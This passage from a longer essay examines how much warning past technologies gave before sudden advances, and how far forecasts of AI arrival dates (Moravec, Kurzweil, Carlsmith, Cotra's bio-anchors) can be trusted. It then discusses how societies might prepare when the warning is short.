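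Enrico Fermi, who later built the first nuclear reactor, was more doubtful. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made Fermi's doubts famous, along with a similar remark by Wilbur Wright, in an argument that advanced AI will arrive without a clear alarm. In the usual version, Fermi was 90% sure in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible. The primary source is Szilard, who recalled that Fermi first answered "Nuts!" and then called a chain reaction a "remote possibility", which he put at 10%. The physicist Isidor Rabi replied that 10% is not remote if it means that we may die of it.

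The popular version is therefore roughly accurate, although it rests on a recollection by someone who disagreed with Fermi. It leaves out that Fermi's 10% was a guess about something nobody had yet measured. A recollection on Web of Stories confirms that at the end of January 1939 nobody knew whether fission released neutrons. Fermi was already preparing an experiment to find out, and he and others settled the question within weeks. Szilard and Walter Zinn detected the neutrons on 3 March, and Fermi's own experiment also found them.

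By then others were raising the alarm. French physicists published the discovery of the neutrons on 18 March, and in April a German chemist told his government that uranium might make an enormously powerful explosive. Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt in August. Roosevelt appointed a committee in October, but it provided only $6,000 in early support.

The table shows how much warning different people had before the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945.

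| Who | First clear sign | Time before Hiroshima |
|---|---|---|
| Szilard | His idea of a chain reaction, September 1933 | 12 years |
| Nuclear physicists | News of fission, January 1939 | 6.5 years |
| German and US governments | Warnings from scientists, 1939 | about 6 years |
| Harry Truman | Briefings after he became president, April 1945 | under 4 months |
| Most of the public | News of the bombing | none |

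The last row needs some qualification. Badash and colleagues find that in 1939 it was "common knowledge" that a hugely destructive bomb had come closer. But almost nobody expected it as soon as it came, and even nuclear physicists thought that if anyone built such a weapon, it would be the next generation. Secrecy then hid the progress that might have changed people's minds, including the first chain reaction, which Anderson helped to produce in Chicago on 2 December 1942.

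AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* points out that the United States tried to build the bomb almost as soon as it realised the bomb was feasible. This suggests that the bomb was already worth its enormous cost when physicists discovered how to make it. If they had discovered fission decades earlier, when industry was too small to exploit it, the world would probably have had much more warning of the bomb.

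### Superconductors

Specialists had little warning of high-temperature superconductors, even though the research was not secret. Physicists had a successful theory of superconductivity from 1957, and they thought it ruled out superconductors above about 30 K. They had mostly searched among metals and alloys. Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller began testing oxides in 1983, and in 1986 they found a ceramic that superconducted at 35 K.

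AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* rates this first discovery as a jump of only 26 years, and Grace does not consider it robust. The surprise was that the material was a ceramic. Someone who knew about the ceramic but relied on the old trend would have expected a superconductor at 93 K in about 2127, but one was found the year after the ceramic. It also passed a practical threshold, because it could be cooled with liquid nitrogen, which boils at 77 K and costs far less than the liquid helium that older superconductors need.

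The record temperature for superconductivity rose by 14 K a year from 1986 to 1993, when it reached 133 K. At that pace, a room-temperature superconductor would have arrived around 2004. Some materials work at higher temperatures under extreme pressure, but the record at normal pressure stood for three decades, until a team in Texas reported 151 K, according to Sabine's Newsletter. Anyone extrapolating the trend would have been more than a century too late in 1986 and at least two decades too early in 1993.

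### Surprise without a jump, and jumps without surprise

Powered flight astonished the public, but the airspeed record had no unusual jumps in its early years. The first aeroplanes were slow, and later ones gradually got faster. Between 1903 and 1976, the record made only one jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate. That was in 1956, when a British jet raised it by the equivalent of 19 years of progress.

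The same gradual progress produced a sudden jump in the speed record for crossing the Atlantic, because aeroplanes got faster for years before they could fly that far. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane flew at about 30 mph, roughly the speed at which the fastest liner crossed the Atlantic in 1909, but it could fly only a few hundred feet. By 1919 aeroplanes were much faster, and one finally had the range to cross the ocean without stopping, which it did at about four times the liners' record speed.

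The public was surprised mainly because it knew so little. American Heritage's *How Wilbur Wright Taught Europe to Fly* recounts that by October 1905 the Wrights had an aeroplane that could turn, circle and stay up for half an hour, yet the press and public hadn't heard of it. That December, a man who came to Dayton to check their claims found nobody who knew of them until the boy who had delivered his telegrams told him where they lived. The brothers did not fly again until 1908. When Wilbur flew in France that year, thousands of people came to watch, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *I Have Today Seen Wilbur Wright and his Great White Bird*.

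Wilbur is also supposed to have been surprised by his own success. The well-known story is that he told his brother Orville in 1901 that men would not fly for fifty years. *Great Aviation Quotes* traces the remark to Wilbur's speech accepting a gold medal in Paris on 5 November 1908, in which he joked about his failure as a prophet. The blog post *It was encouraging to learn that the work of predecessors could not* quotes the Wrights' biographer Fred Kelly, who wrote that Wilbur said "a thousand years" on the way home from the 1901 gliding experiments.

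Neither version dates from 1901. Wilbur probably did say something like it, since he told the story himself, but the exact number is doubtful. In a May 1900 letter, quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Wilbur Wright*, he had written that he believed human flight was possible. But the 1901 gliders flew badly, partly because the brothers had relied on other people's faulty data. His remark shows how discouraged an expert can be two years before succeeding, but it is weak evidence about how well experts forecast when they consider a question carefully.

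Long-range missiles, by contrast, brought a large jump in speed that anyone who saw rockets improving faster than aeroplanes could have predicted years ahead. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so it must travel at about 7,000 knots to cross even the narrowest part of the Atlantic. The fastest aeroplane in AI Impacts' series for such crossings flew at 288 knots, so the first missile with enough range was bound to be more than 20 times faster.

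People also had plenty of notice of the transatlantic telegraph. The businessman Cyrus Field led five attempts to lay a cable between 1857 and 1866 and raised money for them publicly. The 1858 cable worked for about a month and was far faster than a ship only for short messages. Sending 98 words took 16 hours, so a ship was faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words.

Historical data can show whether a measured trend jumped, but finding out whether outsiders were surprised requires evidence of what they knew at the time. A reader commenting on *A prior for technological discontinuities* points out that even if European ships grew steadily, the Aztecs had no chance to watch them grow, so the first ones they saw were a complete surprise.

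### Objections to the study

A fair objection to AI Impacts' study is that it looked for sudden progress, collecting examples that people already considered abrupt and paying for more. AI Impacts accepts this, and says it wanted to learn how easy large jumps are to find and when they occur, not to measure how common they are. It treats the share of trends with jumps as a loose upper bound for similar technologies.

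In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, Nuño Sempere tried to avoid the problem by examining 50 technologies that he considered a roughly random selection. He found big jumps in between four and 12 of them, or 8% to 24%. The range reflects how often he was unsure. His results rest on his own judgments of each technology's history, which can differ from measured trends. For example, in the database behind the essay (*Added techprior database*, 2020), he rates the Wright brothers as a big jump on the grounds that they were more analytical and capable than earlier pioneers, but AI Impacts' airspeed data show no jump at that point.

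The choice of measure can also determine the result, as the figures for nuclear weapons show. AI Impacts tried to exclude measures that someone had designed to contain a jump or that nobody cares about. It found that the 16 measures of a single product feature, such as a ship's size, averaged 4.6 jumps each, while the other 22 averaged 0.7. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that the things people care about most may improve more smoothly, because people search hard for every small gain.

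This is plausible, and it is a reason to use broad measures rather than narrow ones for forecasting. But a smooth measure is easy to find after the event. Someone tracking the cost of explosives in 1938 could have correctly predicted that it wouldn't suddenly fall, without foreseeing that one bomb could soon destroy a city.

How early a technology seems to have arrived also depends on the shape of the curve fitted to earlier data. Isambard Kingdom Brunel's *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Measured against an exponential trend, it was about 400 years early. But the Royal Navy's largest ships had been growing faster than exponentially, along a curve that rose to infinity in the late 1860s. Measured against that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early. The curve soon failed as a forecast, though, since nobody built a larger ship for about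 forty years.

Early records are often too sparse to support any trend. AI Impacts' data on cotton gins, machines that remove seeds from cotton, show jumps of more than 1,000 years in 1747 and 1788. Those jumps could easily vanish if historians found a few more early machines. For this reason, AI Impacts includes only robust jumps on its main list, which leaves out most of the events it found. Grace expects errors in the details but would be surprised if the list of robust events gained or lost more than three.

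### Goals that came late

The study is a search for records that arrived early, so it misses goals that people expected but never reached, because these leave no record to measure. It also doesn't count long stalls as negative jumps, although they are common. AI Impacts has separately noted that the land speed record had stalls of 12, 24 and 27 years, and that the height record for structures stalled for 46 years from 1963.

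Fusion power is the best-known example of a technology that has taken longer than predicted. Fusion joins light nuclei, as the Sun does, instead of splitting heavy ones. At a United Nations conference in 1955, the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would learn to control fusion within two decades. In December 2022, an American laboratory got 3.15 million joules from a fusion experiment that used 2.05 million joules of laser light, but the lasers drew about 300 million joules of electricity. No fusion plant supplies a power grid yet.

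Lack of money explains part of the delay in fusion power. In 1980 the US Congress set a goal of running a demonstration plant by about 2000 and called for a much larger research budget, but spending fell instead. The Manhattan Project, which built the first nuclear weapons, received about $26 billion in 2014 dollars within a few years. Fusion is harder to achieve in a power plant than fission, so the same funding might not have produced results as quickly.

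Early AI researchers were overconfident as well. In 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 40. In 1965 Simon wrote that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. They were far from that in 1985, and they still can't do all of it.

These forecasts are famous because they failed, and AI Impacts' cases attracted attention because they seemed sudden, so neither collection can show whether technologies more often arrive early or late.

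People can also make both kinds of error about the same technology. In 1900 the chemist Henry Bolton wondered whether radium would soon light bicycle lamps, and for decades Soddy and others predicted the release of atomic energy. Someone who dismissed every such forecast would have been right for 38 years, but in 1939 they would also have dismissed the atomic bomb, which was less than seven years away.

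## How far ahead can the date of a goal be forecast?

Forecasts of technology have been both too early and too late, so a forecast is more useful with an estimate of its likely error. The date of a goal that depends on computing is determined by how fast computing gets cheaper, how much computing the goal needs, and what else it needs. Economists have tested forecasts of falling costs against decades of data. Estimates of the computing required differ by factors of thousands or more, and very little data exists on what else a goal might need.

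### Error bars for a trend

The study of 53 technologies by Farmer and Lafond shows how to put an error bar on a cost forecast. They treat the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it moves by a fixed amount μ (the drift, which is negative when costs fall) plus a random shock:

log cost this year = log cost last year + μ + shock

Analysts who fit a trend line usually assume that the cost of computing returns to the line after a bad year. If the cost follows a random walk instead, it continues from its new level after each shock, so shocks accumulate.

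To make a forecast, Farmer and Lafond average the last m yearly changes to estimate the drift, then extend that rate from today's cost. New shocks will push the cost off course, and the estimated drift will be slightly wrong, which matters more the further ahead they forecast. If K is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks, a forecast τ years ahead has:

variance of the error = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

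The τ term comes from new shocks, and the τ²/m term comes from error in the estimated drift, or growth rate. The two terms are equal when the forecast is as long as the record. For longer forecasts, most of the variance comes from error in the growth rate. With five years of data, a 20-year forecast has a variance of 100K², 80% of it from this error. With 20 years of data, the variance falls to 40K².

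Farmer and Lafond tested the method by making 6,391 forecasts from past dates, each using six years of costs and looking up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with distance much as the formula predicts, but the average squared error was about twice the predicted size, because good and bad years tend to come in runs. Adding a correlation between neighbouring years to the formula made the predicted errors fit the actual ones well. They chose the strength of the correlation to match those same errors, but a single value had to work for all 20 forecast lengths.

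Forecasts of up to 11 years ahead showed no significant bias. Over longer periods, progress tended to be slightly slower than predicted, but there were fewer cases to test.

The test may slightly overstate the method's accuracy, because it left out technologies that a forecaster at the start of the record couldn't have known to drop. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, including nuclear electricity, whose cost rose.

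"How predictable is technological progress?" uses solar panels as its main example. Their price per watt fell about 2,330-fold between 1956 and 2013, after inflation. From 33 years of data, the paper predicted that the price would probably keep falling by about 10% a year, with a 5% chance that it would be higher in 2030 than in 2013. The paper also extended the growth in solar energy use, without an error bar, and found that solar could supply 20% of the world's energy consumption by 2027. Solar's share is still well under a tenth.

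Expert opinion isn't necessarily better. Farmer and Lafond note that for several decades, expert forecasts of the cost of US nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three.

### An error band for the brain milestone

On the recent trend, AI chips will close the 57-fold gap to Kurzweil's brain milestone, 10^16 cps for $1,000, around the end of 2035.

The formula also needs a value for the noise. The history of AI chips is too short to estimate it well, but Farmer and Lafond give 0.24 for transistors and 0.38 for DRAM, the standard kind of computer memory. The record for AI chips is about nine years long, from NVIDIA's P100 to its GB300. For a ten-year forecast with transistor-like noise, the variance is 0.24² × (10 + 100/9) = 1.2. The standard deviation is therefore 1.1 on the log scale, or a factor of three. Including the correlation between years raises that factor to 4.3.

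The table converts this into dates.

| Noise in the trend | Within one standard deviation | Within two standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Like transistors | 2033 to 2040 | 2031 to 2051 |
| Like DRAM | 2032 to 2045 | 2030 to after 2100 |

The range extends further on the late side because slow growth takes longer to reach the goal, which leaves more time for errors to build up. Even with nine years of data on a fairly steady trend, we therefore can't forecast the date to within a decade with much confidence.

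Over the same number of years, date forecasts are hardly more precise for technologies that improve faster, because those technologies also have larger shocks, roughly in proportion.

The bands also assume that the underlying growth rate stays the same, but in Nordhaus's figures the yearly fall in the cost of computing varied from 22% to 74% between postwar decades. Farmer and Lafond suggest that Moore's law may be a reasonable approximation only over 50 years or less, so their method can't be used to defend a chart that runs to 2100.

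### How much computing does a brain do?

So far the target has been fixed at 10^16 cps, but nobody knows how much computing would match a brain. Moravec based his estimate on the retina, the layer at the back of the eye that begins to process an image. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, gives the steps:

- About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, each reporting an edge or a movement in one patch of the image.
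- The retina processes about ten images a second, which makes ten million detections.
- A robot-vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second.
- The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10^14 instructions a second.

According to *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, Kurzweil reached his higher figure of 10^19 by multiplying 10^11 neurons by 1,000 connections each, 100 signals a second per connection, and 1,000 calculations per signal. His lower figure, 10^16, is for reproducing what each region of the brain does without simulating every cell in detail.

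The most thorough review is *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020). Carlsmith wrote it for the funder Open Philanthropy after consulting more than 30 experts. He considers 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second plausible. He thinks 10^15 is more likely than not to be enough, and gives less than a 10% chance that matching the brain requires more than 10^21.

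His shorter account, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, explains the range. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses (connections between neurons), and he estimates that each carries a signal 0.1 to 1 times a second. At 1 to 100 FLOP per signal, the total is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second.

Kurzweil and Carlsmith roughly agree on the number of connections in the brain. But Kurzweil's detailed simulation needs 100,000 calculations a second for each connection, while Carlsmith's range is 0.1 to 100. They disagree about how often neurons fire and how much detail matters, and better measurements could settle at least the first.

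The next table shows when $1,000 would buy each amount of computing if AI chips' performance per dollar kept doubling every 1.7 years. It treats instructions, FLOP and 8-bit operations as equivalent, which overstates the chips' performance.

| Estimate | Operations per second | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 10^14 | 2024 |
| Carlsmith, probably enough | 10^15 | 2030 |
| Kurzweil, function of each region | 10^16 | 2035 |
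| Carlsmith, top of plausible range | 10^17 | 2041 |
| Kurzweil, detailed simulation | 10^19 | 2052 |
| Carlsmith, under 10% chance of needing more | 10^21 | 2064 |

Each tenfold increase takes 5.6 years, so the five orders of magnitude between Moravec's figure and Kurzweil's figure for a detailed simulation spread the date over 28 years. Faster growth would narrow that spread to 15 years on Kurzweil's accelerating curve, and to about seven at the pace of training compute for leading language models, which doubles every 5.2 months.

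There are good reasons to doubt every figure in the table. Carlsmith objects that the retina does much more than detect edges and movement, such as anticipating motion and adapting to different lighting. Neural networks that predict the retina's output use 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP per second, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. Scaling that range up to the whole brain gives 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP per second, depending on whether one scales by mass, number of neurons, energy use or something else. But the networks may be far less efficient than they could be, so Carlsmith treats this as only weak evidence that his range is too low.

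Physics gives a rough upper limit on the computing needed to match the brain. The brain runs on about 20 watts, and at body temperature Landauer's limit means that much power can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. Carlsmith thinks the requirement is unlikely to be higher than this kind of limit suggests, though he doesn't consider the argument conclusive.

Moravec uses chess to check his estimate of the human brain's computing power. Deep Blue reached world-champion level with about 1/30 of that estimate, and he finds it plausible that Kasparov could apply about 1/30 of his brainpower to chess. But modern software could have played at that level on a 1994 personal computer, with less than a millionth of the estimate. The 1/30 therefore reflects the chess software of 1997 and is not evidence about Kasparov's brain.

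Studying the brain can show how much computing is enough, but the minimum could be much lower. Carlsmith compares this to building a brick bridge when the only existing bridge is made of steel. You might work out that 100,000 bricks would be enough to replace it, but you wouldn't know whether a better design needed only half as many.

### Why enough hardware may not be enough

In the early 1970s, most AI researchers didn't think hardware was the main obstacle. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) writes that his adviser, John McCarthy, thought existing computers were powerful enough and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs, joking that these would take two Newtons and three Einsteins. Moravec thought those computers were about a million times too slow.

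Moravec was probably right that the machines of 1970 were too slow, but faster hardware alone didn't bring human-level ability. By 2020 the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, which cost about $1 billion, could do 4 × 10^17 FLOP per second, above Carlsmith's plausible range. No AI system of the time came close to matching everything a brain can do.

Part of the problem is that operations per second are only one measure of a computer. Carlsmith mentions a brain simulation by Eugene Izhikevich that would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store the strengths of all its connections. Izhikevich didn't have that much memory, so his program regenerated the anatomy at every time step.

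The larger problem is software, which modern AI developers produce mostly by training neural networks. Training a network takes far more computing than running it. One image-recognition network uses about 10^10 FLOP to classify a picture but took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as much. Comparing a chip with a brain estimates only the computing needed to run the system, not to train it.

### Cotra's forecast

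Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried to include the cost of training in a 2020 forecast. She estimated when a company could afford to train "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, a blog post on her report, describes the method.

Cotra began with Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP per second for the brain and multiplied it by ten in case AI systems are less efficient. Since nobody knows how much training such a system needs, she used six comparisons with biology, called anchors, and gave each a weight.

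| Anchor | Training compute (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| What one brain computes by the age of 32 | 10^24 | 5% |
| Brain-sized neural network, feedback within minutes | 10^30 | 20% |
| Brain-sized neural network, feedback within hours | 10^33 | 30% |
| Brain-sized neural network, feedback over years | 10^36 | 15% |
| Network with as many parameters as the genome has | 10^33 | 10% |
| What all animals computed during evolution | 10^41 | 10% |

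The remaining 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is too low. Before adjustments, the lifetime figure is 10^15 FLOP per second multiplied by the billion seconds in 32 years. For evolution, Cotra multiplied 10^16 seconds by 10^20 animals doing 10^5 FLOP per second each, as if every animal were a tiny worm.

The feedback times matter because a network learns more slowly when it takes longer to tell whether a change has improved its performance. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* defines this "effective horizon" as the amount of data needed to tell whether a change helps or hurts.

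Cotra then estimated how quickly the training would become affordable. In 2020 a dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP, so 10^33 FLOP would have cost $10 quadrillion. She assumed that the price of computing would halve every 2.5 years and that better algorithms would halve the computing required every two to three years. She also expected the budget for the largest training run to reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years. Combining these estimates gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

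One criticism is that the anchors may have nothing to do with what AI needs. Astral Codex Ten imagines a Victorian scientist who notices that the Moon travels through space and concludes that ships will do the same once they are as big as the Moon. Yudkowsky also expected new methods to make the comparison irrelevant. He thought AI would arrive before the 2050s, either because existing methods paid off quickly or because researchers would have decades to find better ones.

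So far, however, the biggest mistake seems to have been the growth rate. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, from February 2026, compares Cotra's assumptions with Epoch AI's data. Cotra expected effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms, to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew about 10.7-fold. She was close on spending and chip prices, but she expected algorithms to make training 1.3 times as efficient each year, and they made it about three times as efficient.

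Cotra had warned that she had spent the least time on this part. She relied mainly on one study, in which the computing needed to match a 2012 image-recognition network halved every 16 months. She then assumed slower progress for transformative AI because it is a harder and less well-defined problem. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already made most of the gains.

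GPT-3 took about 10^23 FLOP to train in 2020, ten orders of magnitude less than the middle anchor of 10^33. By a rough calculation, effective compute would reach that anchor in 2038 if it grew 3.6-fold a year. Cotra's median was later partly because she expected spending to grow more slowly after 2025. At 10.7-fold growth a year, effective compute would reach the anchor in about 2030. John Crox, who put Epoch AI's figures into a later version of Cotra's model, also got 2030.

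The size of the target has a fairly small effect on the forecast date. At 10.7-fold annual growth, moving the anchor from 10^30 to 10^36 adds only six years. When Astral Codex Ten changed the weights and several other assumptions in 2022, the median moved from 2052 to about 2065. The growth rate had a larger effect because an error in it compounds every year. Marius Hobbhahn, another AI researcher, had criticised the model for using single values for growth rates instead of ranges, which leaves out the uncertainty in Farmer and Lafond's τ²/m term.

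Even with the growth rate corrected, the 2030 date depends on the model's anchors and on growth continuing at 10.7-fold a year. By 2025, when Crox made the correction, many people already expected AI of this kind around 2030, so the agreement is weaker evidence for the model than it would have been in 2020.

### How earlier dates turned out

Moravec's own forecasts go back further than Cotra's, and Moravec has described how they changed.

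| Date of forecast | Operations per second for a brain | Computer he had in mind | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10^12 | A project costing a few billion dollars | about 1984 |
| Late 1970s | 10^12 | A supercomputer | about 2000 |
| Mid-1980s | 10^13 | A $10,000 computer | 2020 to 2030 |
| Late 1990s | 10^14 | A $1,000 computer | about 2030 |

Over about 25 years, the expected date moved more than 45 years later. His estimate of the brain's computing power rose 100-fold in that time, which is fewer than seven doublings. The budget fell from a few billion dollars to $1,000, which is equivalent to more than 21 doublings, so most of the delay came from assuming a much smaller budget.

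The later entries did well as forecasts of hardware. By 2020 a chip costing about $10,000 could do up to 10^14 FLOP per second, ten times what Moravec had predicted in the mid-1980s for that price. AI chips reached 10^14 operations a second for $1,000 around 2024, several years ahead of his forecast, but Kurzweil's price milestone is running about 12 years late. If Moravec's estimate of the brain is right, the hardware for a humanlike robot is now cheap, yet nobody has built one. His long-range forecasts predicted the price of computing well, but not what people could do with it.

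Agreement among forecasters did not guarantee accuracy either. In 2022 Astral Codex Ten noted that Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts, had the same median as Cotra, 2052. In a survey, 352 AI experts had given 2062 for machines that outperform humans at all tasks. The experts answered before Cotra's report, but the Metaculus forecasters could have read it. Cotra moved her estimate to 2040 in 2022, and by February 2026 Astral Codex Ten put the usual range of estimates between the late 2020s and the 2040s. These are changes of opinion, and it is not yet known whether the newer dates are more accurate.

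Shorter-term forecasts are easier to check. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the predictions of 421 people with what happened about a year later.

| Measure | At time of forecast | Median forecast | Result for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended machine-learning problems (RE-Bench) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Fixing faults in software (SWE-bench Verified) | 55% | 88% | 81% |
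| Cybersecurity competitions (Cybench) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Simple computer tasks (OSWorld) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| Hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 2% | 40% | 41% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top US problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters expected very rapid progress on the tests and were mostly right. Many had already seen OpenAI's o3 model raise the best FrontierMath score to 24% and the best SWE-bench score to 72%, which made both forecasts easier. They did worse on events outside the laboratory. They gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons from medium to high, and it did. One event doesn't prove that 30% was wrong, but Epoch AI thinks the group underestimated how much AI could help people without expert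 training.

Revenue forecasts were among the least accurate. Many respondents assumed that revenue would grow two to three times a year. Part of the error came from an outdated starting figure, since revenue at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Even from the correct figure, growth of 2.5 times a year would have brought revenue to $30.4 billion in September 2026. Revenue reached that level about nine months earlier because it grew 4.8-fold.

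The respondents came mainly through a newsletter and social media, and half of them expected machines to surpass human workers at every task by 2030. Respondents who gave later dates predicted the test results about as well as those who gave earlier ones. Success at one-year forecasts is therefore weak evidence of whose date for human-level AI is right.

### How wrong dates affect the warning

A forecast that is too early makes the warning look shorter than it is. Someone who relied on Moravec's 1974 estimate would have expected humanlike machines in about ten years, but more than 50 years later nobody has built one. Anyone who rushed to prepare would not have known what those machines would be like. After several such dates have passed, people may also ignore a correct forecast.

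When a forecast puts a goal too late, correcting it can shorten the warning without any sudden advance. In 2020, Cotra's median forecast gave 32 years' notice. Six years later, 26 years should have remained, but the corrected model gave only about four. Growth had been fast throughout, and the forecast changed because the corrected model used the measured growth rate instead of the assumed one.

A reader commenting on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions*, which checks a scenario of very fast AI progress against events, asks whether such revisions will be visible far in advance or happen suddenly. Cotra's case suggests that the evidence can build gradually while the published date changes all at once. Only people who track the growth rate, and don't just remember the date, can see a revision coming.

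Planners would get more notice from a range of dates than from a median. In 2020, Cotra gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031. If it does arrive in 2031, her median will have been two decades too late, but anyone willing to act on a 10% chance will have had 11 years' notice. They would also have to accept that such warnings usually turn out to be false alarms.

Faster growth reduces the error in the forecast date, measured in years, but it also reduces the notice. Suppose observers think a technology is at 1% of the level a goal requires. If it doubles every 1.7 years, they expect 11 years' notice, and if it doubles every 5.2 months, they expect just under three years. If the goal requires only a tenth of the level they think it does, they get half the notice they expected at either speed.

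## How can anyone prepare when the warning may be short?

Waiting for a warning is safe only if the warning time is longer than the preparation time. Nobody can know in advance how long either will be, so the choice between starting early and waiting depends on how likely each is to turn out badly and how much harm would result.

### When waiting is a mistake

Suppose an adequate response takes five years to put in place, and people notice a technology when it reaches 1% of the level needed for a given goal. By the warning-time formula, they get 2.2 years' notice if the technology doubles every four months, 6.6 years if it doubles every year, and 11.3 years if it doubles every 1.7 years. If all three rates are equally likely, anyone who waits until then to start has a one in three chance of being too late. That chance would rise to two in three if the response took seven years, and fall to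 zero if it took two.

Let p be the chance that the warning is too short, L the loss that being ready would prevent, and C the extra cost of starting now. Starting now pays if:

p × L > C

If p is one third, the loss has to be more than three times the extra cost, C. C is usually much less than the full cost of preparing, because someone who waits will have to pay for most of the work later anyway. It covers only what starting early adds, such as interest on the money and work that people have to redo.

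Early work may also be useless, for example if the technology takes an unexpected form. If u is the chance that the work helps, the condition becomes p × u × L > C. The table shows how large the loss must be, as a multiple of the extra cost.

| Chance that the warning is too short | Early work certain to help | 50% chance that it helps | 10% chance that it helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 20 | 100 |
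| 33% | 3 | 6 | 30 |
| 60% | 1.7 | 3.3 | 17 |

A city that could prevent $1 billion of damage by spending an extra $40 million should start now in seven of these nine cases.

Unfinished preparations usually give some protection, so less is lost by waiting. If protection grew in proportion to the time spent, 2.2 years of work would give 44% of the full protection. Waiting would then lose 19% of L on average instead of 33%, and starting early would be worthwhile only if L were more than five times the extra cost.

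To be ready even after the shortest warning, people need to finish only 2.8 years' worth of a five-year programme beforehand. They can begin with the slow steps that will be useful whatever happens, such as training specialists and building test laboratories. This works only if the warning is still at least 2.8 years away. If a technology that doubles every four months is already at 1% of its goal, the programme will be late even if it starts today, unless people speed it up or slow the technology's progress.

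### Will anyone agree that it is time to act?

The calculation assumes that people act once warned. In 2017 Yudkowsky argued that with advanced AI they won't, because no event before it arrives will make it socially acceptable to act.

His argument starts from an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. They let smoke into a room where people were filling in questionnaires. People who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, but only three of the eight three-person groups did. People placed with two actors who pretended not to care reported it 10% of the time. The usual explanation is that people try to look calm and take the calm of others as a sign that nothing is wrong.

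Yudkowsky argues that a fire alarm is fairly weak evidence of a fire, since most alarms are false. It works because everyone who hears it knows that everyone else has heard it too, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. He expects no equivalent for AI, because people can always dispute what an advance means. When a computer beat the world chess champion, for instance, people learned partly that AI had improved and partly that chess was easier than they had thought. Researchers also judge how far away a goal is by how hard their own work feels, and work at the edge of a field always feels hard. Yudkowsky therefore thinks that people who wait to feel certain before preparing will not have started when the technology arrives.

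Grace (2021) agrees with about half of this but doubts that people need an alarm. Fire alarms often fail to make people act, too. In a filmed repeat of the smoke experiment, the participant sitting with actors stayed in the room even though an alarm was also ringing. Grace argues that outside the laboratory, concern usually builds in small steps. One person asks whether anyone else can smell something, another goes to look, and the group gradually decides what to do.

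Grace gives the ozone layer as an example. A few scientists were worried first, a 1976 report by the US National Academy of Sciences supported them, and several countries then banned the chemicals that were damaging it. She accepts that embarrassment slows this process, and she isn't sure it will be fast enough for AI.

If Yudkowsky is right, people should act now because their uncertainty will never lift. If Grace is right, they should follow the evidence as it builds up and correct for their wish to look calm. She also points out that people build fire alarms. Somebody decides in advance what will set off the alarm and what everyone must do when it rings, and people can write such a rule long before a fire without appearing to panic.

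The reaction to AI in 2025 and 2026 looks more like Grace's gradual escalation. At the end of 2025, only 0.6% of Americans named technology as the country's top problem. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that AI could soon improve faster than people can understand or control it. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development, and other major developers backed him, according to White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*. Yudkowsky had expected the heads of major research groups to keep dismissing such fears almost until the end.

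But he also conceded that the signs might become blatant shortly before the end. His main claim was that people wouldn't agree on what to do, and they still don't. White found that policymakers were divided over the September proposal, and the blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic itself released a new model ten days after Amodei's essay.

### The Collingridge dilemma

People who agree that it is time to act may still not know what to do. In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described a dilemma of control. While a technology is new, people can change it easily, but they don't know enough about its effects to justify doing so. *Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty* quotes him as writing that by the time they know enough, "control has become costly and slow". Collingridge's example was the car. Changing its design would have been easy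 in 1908, but nobody could foresee what the exhaust of millions of cars would do to the air.

Fast growth makes this harder, because it leaves little time between discovering a harm and depending on its cause.

Edward Parson, a law professor at UCLA, finds in *Social Control of Technological Risks* that societies have often controlled the risks of new technologies anyway. Sometimes the technology is new but the harm is familiar. If a new engine emits a known pollutant, regulators don't need decades of study before they act, although they have often acted only after millions of dirty cars were on the road. In aviation and nuclear power, serious accidents are rare and hard to predict, but a small number of expert organisations run the equipment, so they can build in several layers of protection.

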